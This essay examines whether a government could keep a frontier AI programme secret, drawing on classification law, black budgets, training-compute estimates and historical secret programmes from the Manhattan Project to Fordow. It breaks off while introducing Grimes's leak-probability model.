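# Could a Secret Government AI Programme Stay Hidden?

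## What the claim says, and how governments classify programmes

Hardly anyone disputes that governments do some of their work on artificial intelligence (AI) in secret, as they do with weapons, codebreaking and spy satellites. The disputed claim is that a state could build AI at least as good as the best public systems and hide it from the public for a long time. Some think an intelligence agency may already be ahead of AI companies. Others think the chips, electricity and staff required would reveal any such project.

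The two camps often argue about different things. "A secret government AI programme" can mean analysts using a chatbot on a closed network or a hidden data centre used to train a system more capable than anything on sale, and secrecy law covers both.

### Classification

Only certain people may lawfully see classified information. In the United States, presidents set most of the classification rules by executive order and Congress sets some by statute, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*. The main rules are in the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which sets three levels. An official may mark information Confidential if its release could reasonably be expected to damage national security, Secret if the expected damage is serious, and Top Secret if it is exceptionally grave. The official must be able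 to describe the damage, and the information must fit one of eight categories. AI work easily fits several of these, including intelligence methods, cryptology, and scientific or technological matters relating to national security.

A person needs a clearance, a signed non-disclosure agreement and a "need to know" to read a classified document. Much of the restriction comes from the need to know. An engineer with a Top Secret clearance has no right to see the Top Secret project in the next room unless the engineer's work requires it.

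The order covers only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. It does not cover a model that a company trains with its own money on its own chips until the government contracts for the work or otherwise gains control of it. Officials may also classify a compilation of unclassified facts if the combination reveals something new and damaging. An agency's tally of its own openly advertised chip purchases could therefore, in principle, become secret. A leak does not lift classification, so a fact can be widely published and still be classified.

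Classification lasts ten years by default, and officials may set up to twenty-five, with exceptions for such things as human sources and key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. In practice, declassification is slower. The US military has a backlog of about 140 million paper pages, and an Air Force notice of August 2026 described high error rates and frequent overclassification, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. Lauren Harper, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, calls overclassification rampant and says that administrations of both parties have exploited it. If she is right, the fact that an agency has classified an AI project is poor evidence that the project is important, large or good.

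### Special access programmes and compartments

The US government protects its most sensitive work through special access programmes, which have tighter access rules than their secrecy level alone requires. Under the Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024), officials use one when the threat to specific information is exceptional and ordinary protection is not enough, or when a statute requires it. They must restrict access to the minimum number of people. Under the 2009 order, the number with access should also ordinarily be "reasonably small", though the order gives no figure. A project with as many staff as a leading AI company would have difficulty meeting that condition.

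Compartmentation makes secrets easier to keep by dividing the work so that each person knows only the part he or she needs. The Department of Defense's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024) arranges programmes in three tiers, with broad "umbrellas" divided into compartments and compartments into sub-compartments. A secret AI project could keep the origin of its training data in one sub-compartment and the targets of the finished system in another, and the technicians who install the chips would need access to neither.

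The same instruction distinguishes programmes by how much officials may admit:

- **Acknowledged.** Officials may confirm that the programme exists. Its technologies, methods and other details stay classified.
- **Unacknowledged.** Officials may not confirm the programme's existence to anyone without authorised access.
- **Waived.** This is an unacknowledged programme for which the Secretary of Defense has also waived the normal reporting to Congress, so that only a few senior members and staff hear of it.

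The Federation of American Scientists, a research group that follows government secrecy, cites Timber Wind, a nuclear rocket project, as a former unacknowledged programme. American rules therefore already allow a programme whose very existence is secret, as the strong version of the claim supposes. Whether anyone could hide one of the necessary size is a separate question, because a classification order binds people with clearances but not a satellite company or a local newspaper.

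### Black budgets

Legislatures normally publish what they spend, but a black budget is public money for classified programmes that appears only as a total or under an uninformative heading. Black budgets for nuclear programmes go back to the wartime atomic bomb project, whose early funding came from money President Roosevelt could spend at his discretion (Wellerstein, 2013, *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*).

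The United States publishes two intelligence budget totals. Congress appropriated $78.1 billion for the National Intelligence Program in fiscal year 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations*. That programme funds agencies including the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts signals and breaks codes. The Military Intelligence Program received a further $30.9 billion, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW Discloses $31B FY26 Military Intelligence Program Budget*. A 2007 law requires the government to publish the first total. Defence secretaries have disclosed the second for every year since 2007, although no law requires it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

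The government publishes almost no detail beyond the totals. For fiscal year 2027 the Pentagon has requested $50.0 billion for military intelligence, about $19 billion more than it received for 2026. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request* gives no breakdown. (The Department of Defense has used "Department of War" as a second name since September 2025.) An outsider can see the increase but cannot tell whether any of it would buy computer chips.

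The totals still give a sense of how large a project they could hide. A project costing $300 million a year would be too small to notice. One costing $30 billion a year would be about as large as the whole Military Intelligence Program for 2026, so it would have to displace other work, appear as growth, or draw on money outside the two programmes. Some money does sit outside them. The military total excludes some drone programmes whose main purpose is not intelligence, according to UA.News' *Pentagon announces US military intelligence budget of $30.9 billion*. The armed services also have their own classified accounts for weapons and research.

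### How China differs

China's system looks similar on paper. Its Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, has three levels, with normal maximum secrecy terms of thirty, twenty and ten years, and covers science and technology as well as defence. But the Communist Party directs secrecy work, and the revised law makes this explicit. Beijing publishes a total budget for defence but not for intelligence, and it has published no counterpart to the American grades of acknowledged, unacknowledged and waived. No opposition party sits on a committee with a right to briefings, and no domestic newspaper could safely print a leak. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 also obliges organisations, including companies, to support state intelligence work, which makes it harder to distinguish a company's project from the state's.

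### Compute, training and chips

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model predicts its training data well. Compute is the processing capacity that training requires. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability reached so far.

A common rule of thumb estimates the number of arithmetic operations in a training run as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the data. For 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens, that comes to about 10^26 operations. The Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 10^15 operations a second at the precision usual in training, and a well-run project might get 40 per cent of that in practice. The run would then need roughly 2.9 million chip-days, which could be 29,000 chips for a hundred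 days or 2,900 chips for nearly three years. A programme could therefore use fewer chips by training for longer, but it would finish late in a field that moves quickly.

Governments and companies own many types of chip, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents. Nvidia's older A100 does arithmetic about a third as fast as an H100, so three A100s count as about one H100. The unit measures arithmetic speed but not memory or the links between chips, so a group of weak chips is usually worse for training than the H100s it counts as.

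Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller body of data. Adapting a model to a specialised set of documents usually costs a small fraction of the original training run, though developers now sometimes spend heavily on fine-tuning that uses trial and error to improve a model's general reasoning. Running a model, or inference, means using the finished weights to produce answers. One copy of a large model may need only a server or two, but running thousands of copies at once requires a data centre.

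### Three questions inside the claim

The claim that a programme "could stay hidden" leaves three things open. The first is who the secret is kept from. The public, the legislature and rival intelligence services have different means of finding out, so a programme hidden from one may not be hidden from the others. The wartime atomic bomb project stayed hidden from most of Congress and the American public but, as Wellerstein points out, not from Stalin.

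What is hidden can also vary. A government might conceal that a programme exists, or only its size, capability or purpose. One of these is often known without the others. The military intelligence total shows size but not purpose. A photograph of a data centre shows that the building exists and, from its cooling equipment, roughly how much power it uses, but not what the model inside can do. Capability is probably the easiest of the four to hide, and existence is the hardest if the programme is large.

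Classification periods are measured in decades, but AI models go out of date in months. The sponsors of a secret AI programme might therefore be satisfied with eighteen months of concealment, which would be a poor result for a stealth aircraft.

The claim can be tested once it specifies who is hiding what, from whom, and for how long. Two testable versions are "The US government could hide the capability of a frontier model from the public for a year" and "China could hide the existence of a 100,000-chip training site from American intelligence for five years". Somebody could sensibly believe the first and reject the second.

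### Four kinds of programme

In **classified use of a commercial model**, an agency puts a company's existing product on a secure network and uses it for secret work. ExecutiveGov reports that in May 2026 the Pentagon signed agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Oracle, to deploy AI on its classified networks. These agreements are public, so the claim is false if it means that the arrangement's existence is hidden. It is largely true of the arrangement's purpose, because outsiders do not know which questions the analysts ask.

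**A commercial model further trained on secret data.** An intelligence agency could take a copy of a company's model and fine-tune it on decades of intercepted messages. This might require a few hundred chips, in a building that already holds computers, and a team small enough for a special access programme. The supplier would know that it had handed over a model, but might know nothing else. Even the programme's existence could well stay hidden. The result would be a frontier model with an unusual speciality, though its general ability would still come from the company's training run.

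**A state-run frontier training effort.** If the agency trains its own model from scratch, it must find tens of thousands of chips, or wait years, and it must hire people whom the leading companies also want. The existence of such an effort is much harder to hide.

The best-known proposal of this kind was public. All twelve members of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a congressional advisory body, approved its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The report's first recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as systems at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain and better than the sharpest human minds at every task. It proposed multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a "DX rating", the highest priority in the American system for defence orders.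 Suppliers must put DX orders ahead of others and pass the rating on to their own suppliers. Such a programme could classify its methods and results, but its existence would be public from the first congressional debate.

The name is odd for a public proposal, as Wellerstein had noticed eleven years earlier in other calls for "a new Manhattan Project". Nobody called publicly for the original. A few well-connected insiders lobbied for it in private, and security officers would have silenced anyone who lobbied in public. The commissioners borrowed the project's scale and urgency but did not ask for secrecy. Their recommendation is evidence that some people in Washington wanted a state-backed race to AGI in late 2024. It is very little evidence about whether a hidden programme was already under way, since people without access to one would have made the same recommendation either way.

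**Classifying a company's frontier work.** The state does not need to build anything if a company already has the chips, buildings and staff. Officials could contract for the company's next model, classify the results and forbid employees to discuss them. The public would still know about the company and its data centres, but not how capable its newest model is.

A milder, voluntary version of this arrangement already has a legal basis. In June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to set up a framework under which developers give the government access to leading models thirty days before releasing them to any other organisation, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). The agencies were also to create a classified benchmarking process to decide which models qualify. For about a month, officials may know what a new model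 can do while the public does not. The White House shortened this window from ninety days in an earlier draft, and the order rules out using its terms to make such clearance mandatory. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* that a companion memo directs agencies to form deeper partnerships with AI companies and to guard frontier models and their data centres from foreign adversaries. These measures do not amount to a secret programme, but guards and access lists that keep out foreign spies would also keep out journalists, and a government that wanted to keep models secret for longer could build on them.

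### The case on each side

People were debating whether a government could hide advanced AI in an online forum before large training runs became the usual way to build capable systems. One participant argued that the NSA has a long history of extreme secrecy, that most people know nothing of its secret technology because the secrecy works, and that if the agency developed a superintelligence (a system far beyond human ability in almost every field), it would probably keep it locked in its basement. As it stands, the argument is weak because it gives hardly any reason to think the NSA could build such a system, only that it would hide one. It also takes a lack of public evidence as a sign that the secrecy works, so public silence could never count against it.

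Another participant made the better point that secrecy need not last long. This answered a sceptic who had objected that wartime bomb secrecy was an anomaly and that later attempts to hold back encryption and supercomputers had not worked for long. About four years separated the first American and Soviet nuclear tests, and four years could be decisive if human-level AI can speed up the making of better AI.

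The strongest case for a hidden programme is that states have lawful ways to deny that it exists, money that outsiders cannot trace, and long practice in dividing work so that few people see the whole. They can start from a commercial model, or take over a company's work, instead of building everything themselves. They may need to hide only the capability, and only for a year or two.

Critics of the claim accept that governments have legal powers to keep programmes secret, but argue that these powers are limited. Classification controls documents and cleared employees, while frontier training also depends on chip makers, power companies, builders and a small pool of researchers whose colleagues notice when they stop publishing. AI companies have had the lead, so an agency working alone would have to catch up in secret with rivals who recruit and buy openly. Taking the best model from a company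 would be quicker than building a competitor in secret, but thousands of the company's employees would already know roughly what the government had taken.

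## What earlier secret programmes show

People who think a hidden AI programme is plausible often argue that states have hidden very large projects and very advanced ones before, so they could hide an AI project too. The strength of this argument depends on how closely the earlier projects resemble the proposed one in size, in who was looking for them, and in how long they stayed secret.

The table compares eleven cases. A programme can begin with a decision, a contract or a first test, so the durations are approximate. A dash marks a figure too uncertain to compare.

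| Programme | Hidden from the public | Hidden from rivals | Staff, cost or plant | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project (US, 1942–45) | 3 years | Germany and Japan: until its use. Soviet Union: not at all | 125,310 staff at peak; $2 billion | President Truman's announcement, 1945 |
| Ultra codebreaking (UK, from 1940) | 34 years | Germany: the whole war. Soviet Union: two years or less | Nearly 7,000 staff by early 1944 | A former officer's memoir, 1974 |
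| Public-key cryptography (UK, from 1970) | 27 years | Unclear, but outsiders published the idea in 1976 | Three main researchers | Official disclosure, 1997 |
| Corona spy satellites (US, 1958–72) | 37 years officially | A few years at most | More than 100 launches | Presidential order, 1995 |
| National Reconnaissance Office (US, from 1961) | 31 years officially, about 10 in practice | Unclear | — | Press reports, then official statement, 1992 |
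| F-117 stealth aircraft (US, from 1978) | 10 years | Unclear | 59 production aircraft; about $6.5 billion | Pentagon announcement, 1988 |
| Biopreparat germ weapons (Soviet Union, from about 1973) | About 19 years | About 16 years, with suspicions earlier | About 30,000 staff | Defector, 1989; Russian admission, 1992 |
| NSA wiretapping without warrants (US, from 2001) | 4 years | Unclear | — | *New York Times*, 2005 |
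| NSA's PRISM (US, from 2007) | 6 years | Unclear | About $20 million a year | Edward Snowden's documents, 2013 |
| Natanz enrichment plant (Iran, from about 2000) | About 2 years | Probably less | Halls for about 50,000 centrifuges | Exiled opposition group, 2002 |
| Fordow enrichment plant (Iran, from about 2006) | About 3 years | Less than 3 years | Room for about 3,000 centrifuges | American, British and French leaders, 2009 |

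### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project is the favourite precedent because of its size. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) uses a once-secret personnel history to put peak employment at 125,310, in June 1944. Far more people worked on the project in total, because workers kept leaving and being replaced. Construction crews at Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington state, turned over at about 20 per cent a month. Wellerstein assumes 17 per cent for the whole project and estimates that some 485,000 people had worked on it by August 1945, about one American in 250. This may be too high, because it counts every hire as a new person. If it is roughly right, at least 360,000 people had left, taking whatever they knew with them, before the public heard of the bomb.

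Most Manhattan Project workers did not know what their work would produce, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation. Wellerstein says that the uranium and plutonium sites at Oak Ridge and Hanford took about 80 per cent of the money, while Los Alamos in New Mexico, the centre of the scientific work, took 4 per cent and had a couple of thousand employees at most. An AI project could separate its builders from its researchers in the same way.

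Officials found it harder to deflect questions from Congress than from the construction crews. Albert Engel, a Michigan congressman, threatened to question the unexplained spending on the House floor unless officials told him what it was for, but he eventually backed down. Officials then told a small group of politicians about the project so that they could approve the money and keep their colleagues quiet. The cost rose from an estimated $400 million to $2 billion without a public debate.

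Even so, the project leaked constantly. Counter-intelligence agents handled more than 1,500 cases in which project information reached unauthorised people, according to the official history described in the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*. Most involved careless talk. In 1943 several Protestant clergymen in the South preached about the devastating energy in tiny quantities of uranium 235, and investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

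The worst press leak came on 13 March 1944, seventeen months before Hiroshima. Jack Raper, a columnist for the *Cleveland Press*, had been on holiday in New Mexico and wrote about a guarded "mystery city" called Los Alamos. *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks* (Wellerstein, 2013) reprints the article. Raper gave the town's approximate size, named J. Robert Oppenheimer as its scientific head, and reported that mechanics had to pass on each piece of work before finishing it. He also repeated local theories that Oppenheimer was developing poison gas, explosives, or a beam that would stop the engines of German aircraft.

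Wartime press censorship was voluntary and carried no fines. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, blocked follow-up stories and considered getting the army to send the columnist Raper to the Pacific, until he learned that Raper was in his sixties. The former head of the school that had occupied the Los Alamos site said that everyone in Santa Fe already knew of some scientific project there, but had lost interest when months went by and nobody found out more. Wellerstein says the army's work on an atomic super-weapon was something of an open secret in Washington. History News Network's *The Time a Cleveland Newspaper Divulged the Manhattan Project* contrasts his view with the chief censor's boast of the "best-kept single secret of the war".

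Germany and Japan could have learned a great deal from these leaks. Wellerstein thinks they missed them largely because they had almost no working intelligence network inside the United States, and partly because of luck. The American public was not really trying to find out either. The Manhattan Project shows that a secret can survive hundreds of leaks when nobody capable is collecting them.

The Soviet Union learned of Britain's finding that a uranium bomb was feasible before the US Army had set up the Manhattan Project. A British committee, code-named MAUD, reported the finding in July 1941 and said a bomb might take two or three years. Internal British discussion of the report probably first alerted Soviet intelligence, according to a history from OSTI, the US Department of Energy's technical information office. Vannevar Bush, President Roosevelt's science adviser, briefed the president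 on the report in October 1941. A copy reached Moscow that same month through John Cairncross, a British official spying for the Soviet Union, as the historian David Holloway explains in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018).

The Soviet government did nothing with the information for months, because German troops were approaching Moscow and a weapon three years away was not the priority. Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, also thought the material from his British spies was so good that it might be a trap. A rival can therefore have an accurate report of a secret programme and not believe it.

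Meanwhile Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist, had noticed that American journals were no longer printing new papers on nuclear physics, and he concluded that the work had gone secret. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. The silence had begun before the Manhattan Project, when physicists agreed among themselves in 1940 to hold back papers on chain reactions.

According to a 1995 review of Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* in the New York Review of Books, it is not clear that Flerov's letter alone would have made a difference, although it is sometimes credited with starting the Soviet bomb programme. Moscow also had the MAUD report and intelligence about German work. Stalin ordered a feasibility project in September 1942. From the missing papers, Flerov could infer that an American programme probably existed and roughly what it was about, but not its size, its design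 or how close it was to success. He could notice their absence only because American physicists had previously published so much.

Two years later Moscow also knew the programme's scale, which most members of the US Congress did not. Kurchatov (1944), in *Letter, Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program*, told Beria that the foreign effort had gathered more scientists and engineers than any before it. American security officers did not know how badly they had failed. Aftergood (2014), in *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*, reports that an internal history written in 1944 claimed prompt action had stopped spies from passing on any substantial amount of information. Officials who say today that nobody has penetrated a classified programme may also sincerely believe it and be wrong.

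### Ultra

Ultra is better evidence that a secret can last. It was the intelligence that British codebreakers at Bletchley Park obtained from high-level enemy ciphers, including those of the German Enigma machine. The staff there grew from about 120 in 1939 to nearly 7,000 by the start of 1944, according to History Today's *The Enigma of Ultra*. Yet the public heard nothing substantial about Ultra until the 1970s.

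Aldrich (2004), in *Policing the Past*, shows how much work went into keeping Ultra secret. In July 1945 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee wanted to keep the secret for ever but doubted that it could. Captured German records were becoming available, and any competent historian who compared them with British ones would see that Allied commanders had reacted too quickly to have relied on agents. Since locking up the British files would not prevent this, officials told the government's own war historians about Ultra and ordered them to leave it out. They also vetted the memoirs of generals and ministers. Aldrich calls these official histories the last deception operation of the war. As late as 1968 a book on naval intelligence was published with asterisks where the author had removed his references to Ultra.

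The secret then lasted much longer than Britain's intelligence chiefs had expected. The Manhattan Project's counter-intelligence staff, by contrast, had overrated their security, which suggests that insiders' forecasts are not much use, whether optimistic or pessimistic.

The breaking of Enigma became public in stages. A Polish book described it in 1967, but hardly anyone outside Poland took notice. A French book followed in 1973. The secret became famous only in 1974, when F. W. Winterbotham, a retired Royal Air Force officer who had organised the distribution of Ultra intelligence to commanders, published *The Ultra Secret*. By then British officials were planning a limited release of their own, but that December a minister told Parliament that other veterans were still bound to silence (Hansard, 1974). Researchers could read a first batch of the decrypts by 1977, according to Andrew's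 *The secrets Whitehall will not reveal*.

Winterbotham revealed that the codebreaking had happened but got much of the detail wrong. Louis Tordella, a senior NSA official, reviewed the book for a secret American intelligence journal. *The Ultra Secret by F.W. Winterbotham*, his review, points out that Winterbotham described a single decryption device, when Britain had almost two hundred by 1944, and wrongly said the Japanese navy used Enigma. Tordella was glad the book was so bad, but he still thought it did serious damage, because foreign governments could now judge how good British and American codebreakers had been in the 1940s and work out what they might do with modern computers. No usable technical account appeared until 1982, when the Bletchley mathematician Gordon Welchman published one. His publishers dropped it under pressure from the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, according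 to an introduction to a later paper by Welchman.

Germany did not learn of the codebreaking at Bletchley Park while it still mattered, but the Soviet Union did. Cairncross, who had passed on the MAUD report, moved to Bletchley Park in August 1942, according to *Sonia and the Quebec Agreement* on the history blog Coldspur, and he supplied Moscow with decrypts from there.

Ultra is a closer parallel to a hidden AI capability than the bomb is, because its value lay in knowledge that its owner could use without revealing it. Using that knowledge still created evidence, so British commanders needed a believable alternative explanation whenever they acted on a decrypt. Tordella says that radar gave them one in the air battle over Britain. A government with a secret model that found flaws in enemy software, for example, would face the same problem each time it exploited a flaw.

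### Mathematics, satellites and stealth aircraft

The smallest programme in the table, GCHQ's work on public-key cryptography, was among those that stayed secret longest. Public-key cryptography lets two people communicate secretly without first sharing a key, and it protects most purchases made online. James Ellis showed in 1970 that it was possible. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another in 1974. GCHQ kept the work secret until 1997.

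Outsiders made the same discoveries long before GCHQ disclosed them. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, working in California, published the idea in 1976 along with a method equivalent to Williamson's. Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published the equivalent of Cocks's method in 1977. GCHQ kept its earlier work secret for 27 years, but its technical lead lasted only between two and six years. The long secrecy is therefore not proof that an agency could be decades ahead in AI.

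The American government could hardly hide the rocket launches of Corona, its first successful spy satellite programme, so it told the public that the rockets carried scientific experiments under the name Discoverer. The first film capsule came back in August 1960, and the programme ran until 1972. In 1964 farm workers in Venezuela found a capsule that had come down in the wrong place. The Soviet Union understood within a few years that American satellites were photographing it, and by 1972 the two governments had signed an arms control treaty that relied on such satellites without naming them. For most of the time before President Clinton released the pictures in 1995, the remaining secrets were how good the cameras were and what they had photographed.

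The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs American spy satellites, was an official secret from 1961 to 1992. American newspapers had printed its name by the early 1970s, but the government declined to confirm it. A later episode is more relevant to hidden data centres. In 1994 senators complained that the NRO had built a headquarters costing more than $300 million in a Washington suburb without properly telling them. The building was in plain view and passed for the offices of a private contractor.

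The F-117 was the first operational aircraft designed mainly to avoid radar. It first flew in June 1981, and the Pentagon admitted it existed in November 1988. Pilots flew it at night from a remote base in Nevada. But the defence secretary had said publicly in 1980 that the United States could build aircraft that radar would struggle to detect, and in 1986 a toy company sold a popular model of the supposed stealth fighter, though its shape was wrong. For most of the decade, the public knew that a stealth aircraft probably existed, but not what it looked like or how well it worked.

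Some of the mathematics behind Lockheed's secret stealth aircraft was public. In 1962, the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev published a method of calculating how radio waves scatter off edges. Lockheed's engineers read the American translation and built on it, while the Soviet military made little use of the idea. Many AI methods are also published, and a secret programme could gain as much by noticing the right one early as by inventing something new.

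### Programmes that others exposed

Biopreparat is the most troubling precedent because it was large, illegal and well disguised. The Soviet Union set it up in about 1973, soon after signing a treaty that banned biological weapons. It looked like a civilian organisation that made medicines and vaccines, and parts of it did make them. A former deputy head said it had about 30,000 staff.

Western governments suspected a Soviet weapons programme after anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979. The anthrax had escaped from a military plant that was not part of Biopreparat. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and some American scientists found the explanation believable. Western intelligence did not learn how large and advanced Biopreparat was until 1989, when the institute director Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain. President Yeltsin admitted to a military programme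 in 1992. Despite its satellites and spies, the West had missed the size of a 30,000-person programme for about sixteen years. The buildings were visible, but a vaccine factory and a weapons factory look much the same from above, as do data centres training commercial and military models.

The NSA's surveillance programmes show how such secrets come out in a country with a free press. In October 2001 President Bush authorised the agency to intercept some international communications of people in the United States without court warrants. The *New York Times* revealed this in December 2005, after holding the story for about a year at the government's request. In May 2006 *USA Today* reported that the agency was also collecting the call records of millions of Americans. The government neither confirmed nor explained the collection, and most people forgot about it. In 2013 Edward Snowden, an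 NSA contractor, gave journalists a secret court order that proved it, and slides about PRISM, a programme that obtained data from large internet companies. The slides put PRISM's cost at about $20 million a year, too little for a budget analyst to have found, and satellites could not have photographed the programme.

Iran's enrichment plants are physical sites, and they did not stay secret for long. An exiled opposition group publicly described the site at Natanz in August 2002, and a research institute in Washington identified it in commercial satellite images that December. Iran then built a smaller plant at Fordow, inside a mountain near the city of Qom. The leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced its existence in September 2009. Iran had told international inspectors about it a few days earlier, apparently because it knew that its rivals had found out. American officials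 said that they had been watching the site for several years. The inspectors later obtained commercial images of building work at Fordow from years before the announcement. Anyone could have bought those images, but they were of little use to people who did not know where to look.

### Patterns in the cases

In most of these cases, people knew that something existed well before they knew what it could do. People in Santa Fe knew about Los Alamos, newspapers named the NRO, and toy shops sold model stealth fighters. Newspapers reported the collection of call records in 2006, but it was only proven in 2013. A secret AI programme would probably come out in the same order, with rumours about a site or a contract appearing years before reliable information about the model's abilities. Public-key cryptography is the clear exception. Only a handful of people had worked on it and they had built nothing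 conspicuous, so there was little to start a rumour.

Foreign governments also often learn of a secret programme before the public does. Moscow knew about the bomb before Congress did, and about Ultra three decades before the British public. Washington knew about Fordow before the Iranian public. But Germany failed to detect Ultra for the whole war, even though it used the broken ciphers every day and had strong reason to check them, and the West misjudged Biopreparat for well over a decade. The Soviet successes came mainly from ideologically committed spies who were already in place. A state without such spies may learn only what the press reports.

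The third pattern, that ideas and software have stayed hidden longer than industrial plants, is a loose one. Public-key cryptography stayed secret for 27 years and the Iranian sites for two or three, but Ultra needed thousands of staff and hundreds of machines and still lasted 34 years, while PRISM was mostly software and lasted six. The Manhattan Project's secrecy ended after three years because the United States used the bomb, and nobody knows how much longer Oak Ridge could have gone unexplained. In several cases an insider or an opponent told outsiders where to look, and in none did the size of a plant itself end the secret.

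A frontier AI programme combines both types. The training methods are ideas that fit in a few documents, and the chips sit in a building that uses as much electricity as a town. Judging by these cases, a state could probably hide a better training method for longer than the site where it used it.

### The missing secrets

No one can use these cases to calculate how often secret programmes stay secret, because the list contains only programmes that became public.

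Historians can study only the secret programmes that have become public, so they can overestimate how often secrets fail early. Suppose a government started forty secret programmes, of which ten became public within five years, ten became public after thirty, and twenty are still hidden. A historian would know of only twenty and conclude that half of all such secrets fail within five years, when the true share is a quarter. If 180 programmes were still hidden instead of twenty, the true share would be 5 per cent, but the historian's evidence would be the same.

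There is also a bias in the opposite direction, because writers choose cases like Ultra for their impressive secrecy and leave out programmes that leaked early and were cancelled. Lists of famous cases therefore overstate how well secrecy works among the programmes we know about. The programmes we never discovered may lead us to understate how well it works overall, and nobody knows which error is larger.

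The durations also measure different things, so averaging them would be misleading. Corona stayed classified for 37 years, until 1995, because officials saw no reason to release it earlier, even though everyone interested had known for years that such satellites existed. Fordow's secrecy ended after three years because opponents exposed it.

The secret programmes from the last century that remain undiscovered are probably smaller, on average, than the ones we know about. Large programmes leave more evidence, such as abandoned buildings, pension claims, polluted ground, and former employees who grow old and want to talk. The collapse of the Soviet Union also opened many archives and laboratories at once, which exposed several huge programmes. We can't get an exact rate from this, but it is evidence against the idea that many projects the size of Oak Ridge remain undiscovered. We can infer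 much less about recent programmes, which have had less time to come out.

Past cases show that states can hide large programmes from the public for years and important capabilities for decades, but not that they usually do, or that a particular government is doing so now.

### What has changed since

Wartime conditions helped keep the bomb project secret. The press mostly cooperated, and according to the project's own history, workers kept quiet largely out of patriotism and loyalty to the fighting men. A peacetime AI programme could not count on either to the same extent, but it might still get some cooperation from the press. American editors held the wiretapping story for a year under peacetime conditions at home.

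Commercial satellites have made new construction much harder to hide from private citizens. A student can now buy a picture of Hanford, which a foreign analyst in 1944 could have seen only with the help of a spy or a reconnaissance aircraft. But as Fordow shows, a picture helps only someone who has a reason to look there and can tell what the building is for.

Digital files have made theft easier and more damaging. A spy at Los Alamos could smuggle out drawings, but the Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build reactors, and it tested its first bomb four years after Hiroshima. A trained model's weights are files that anyone with unrestricted access can easily copy, according to the 2025 AI Frontiers article *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*. A thief with enough chips could run the stolen model almost at once. An AI secret that reaches one rival may therefore lose its value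 much faster than the secret of the bomb did.

Isolating AI researchers would also be harder than isolating the staff at Los Alamos. Many of those staff went into town for shopping and at weekends, the site's commander wrote in 1944, so AI Frontiers exaggerates when it says that they had no communication with the outside world. But even the restrictions they did face would be difficult to impose on AI researchers, who could work elsewhere. Dean Ball, a policy researcher quoted in the article, says that top engineers told to live in rural North Dakota would join a start-up instead. By one measure, nearly half of the leading researchers are originally from China, which would complicate American security checks. Sella Nevo, who led a study of AI security at the research organisation RAND, replies that only the small groups working directly with the most sensitive models would need such strict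 conditions.

In *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (2019), Martin and Halina made a broader case against the comparison, arguing that the bomb builders had well-understood physics and a clear goal, while nobody understood the principles of intelligence or agreed on what would count as general AI. There is still no agreement on what would count, but the lack of a theory of intelligence now matters much less for secrecy, because companies have a working method for making more capable models that a state could follow without one. Martin and Halina also wrote that only a devoted, wealthy state, and probably only in wartime, would fund a single project on the Manhattan Project's scale, though AI investment worldwide might add up to that much over several decades. Companies have since spent more than that on AI in peacetime.

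Their point about people has held up better. The wartime government could gather most of the relevant experts into one project, but leading AI researchers work for competing companies. If a state hired many of them, their colleagues could notice they were gone. Flerov's inference from the journals might be harder to repeat, however. AI companies already hold back many of their methods for commercial reasons, so a rival learns very little from another missing paper.

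The larger difference is that private companies lead AI development. Nobody outside government was building a rival atomic bomb or spy satellite in America, so a secret programme could be far ahead simply because it was the only one. A secret AI programme would have to compete with those companies. The nearest precedent is public-key cryptography, where a few academics with small budgets caught up with GCHQ within six years without knowing about its work.

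## Whether the people involved would keep the secret

People who doubt that a large AI programme could stay hidden often say that somebody would talk. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. Building a frontier model takes many skilled people.
2. Each of them has some chance, every year, of giving the secret away, on purpose or by accident.
3. One such leak is enough to end the secrecy.
4. So, given enough people and enough time, the secret will come out.

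The first premise is true of a state that trains its own frontier model, but not of an agency that fine-tunes a commercial one. The second is close to a truism unless someone estimates the chance. The third is doubtful, since the Manhattan Project survived more than a thousand leaks.

### Grimes's model

The best-known attempt to supply the numbers is by the physicist Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, who wanted to test conspiracy theories such as the faked moon landing. For a group of constant size, his formula for the chance that the secret has come out by year t is:

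1 − exp(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N])

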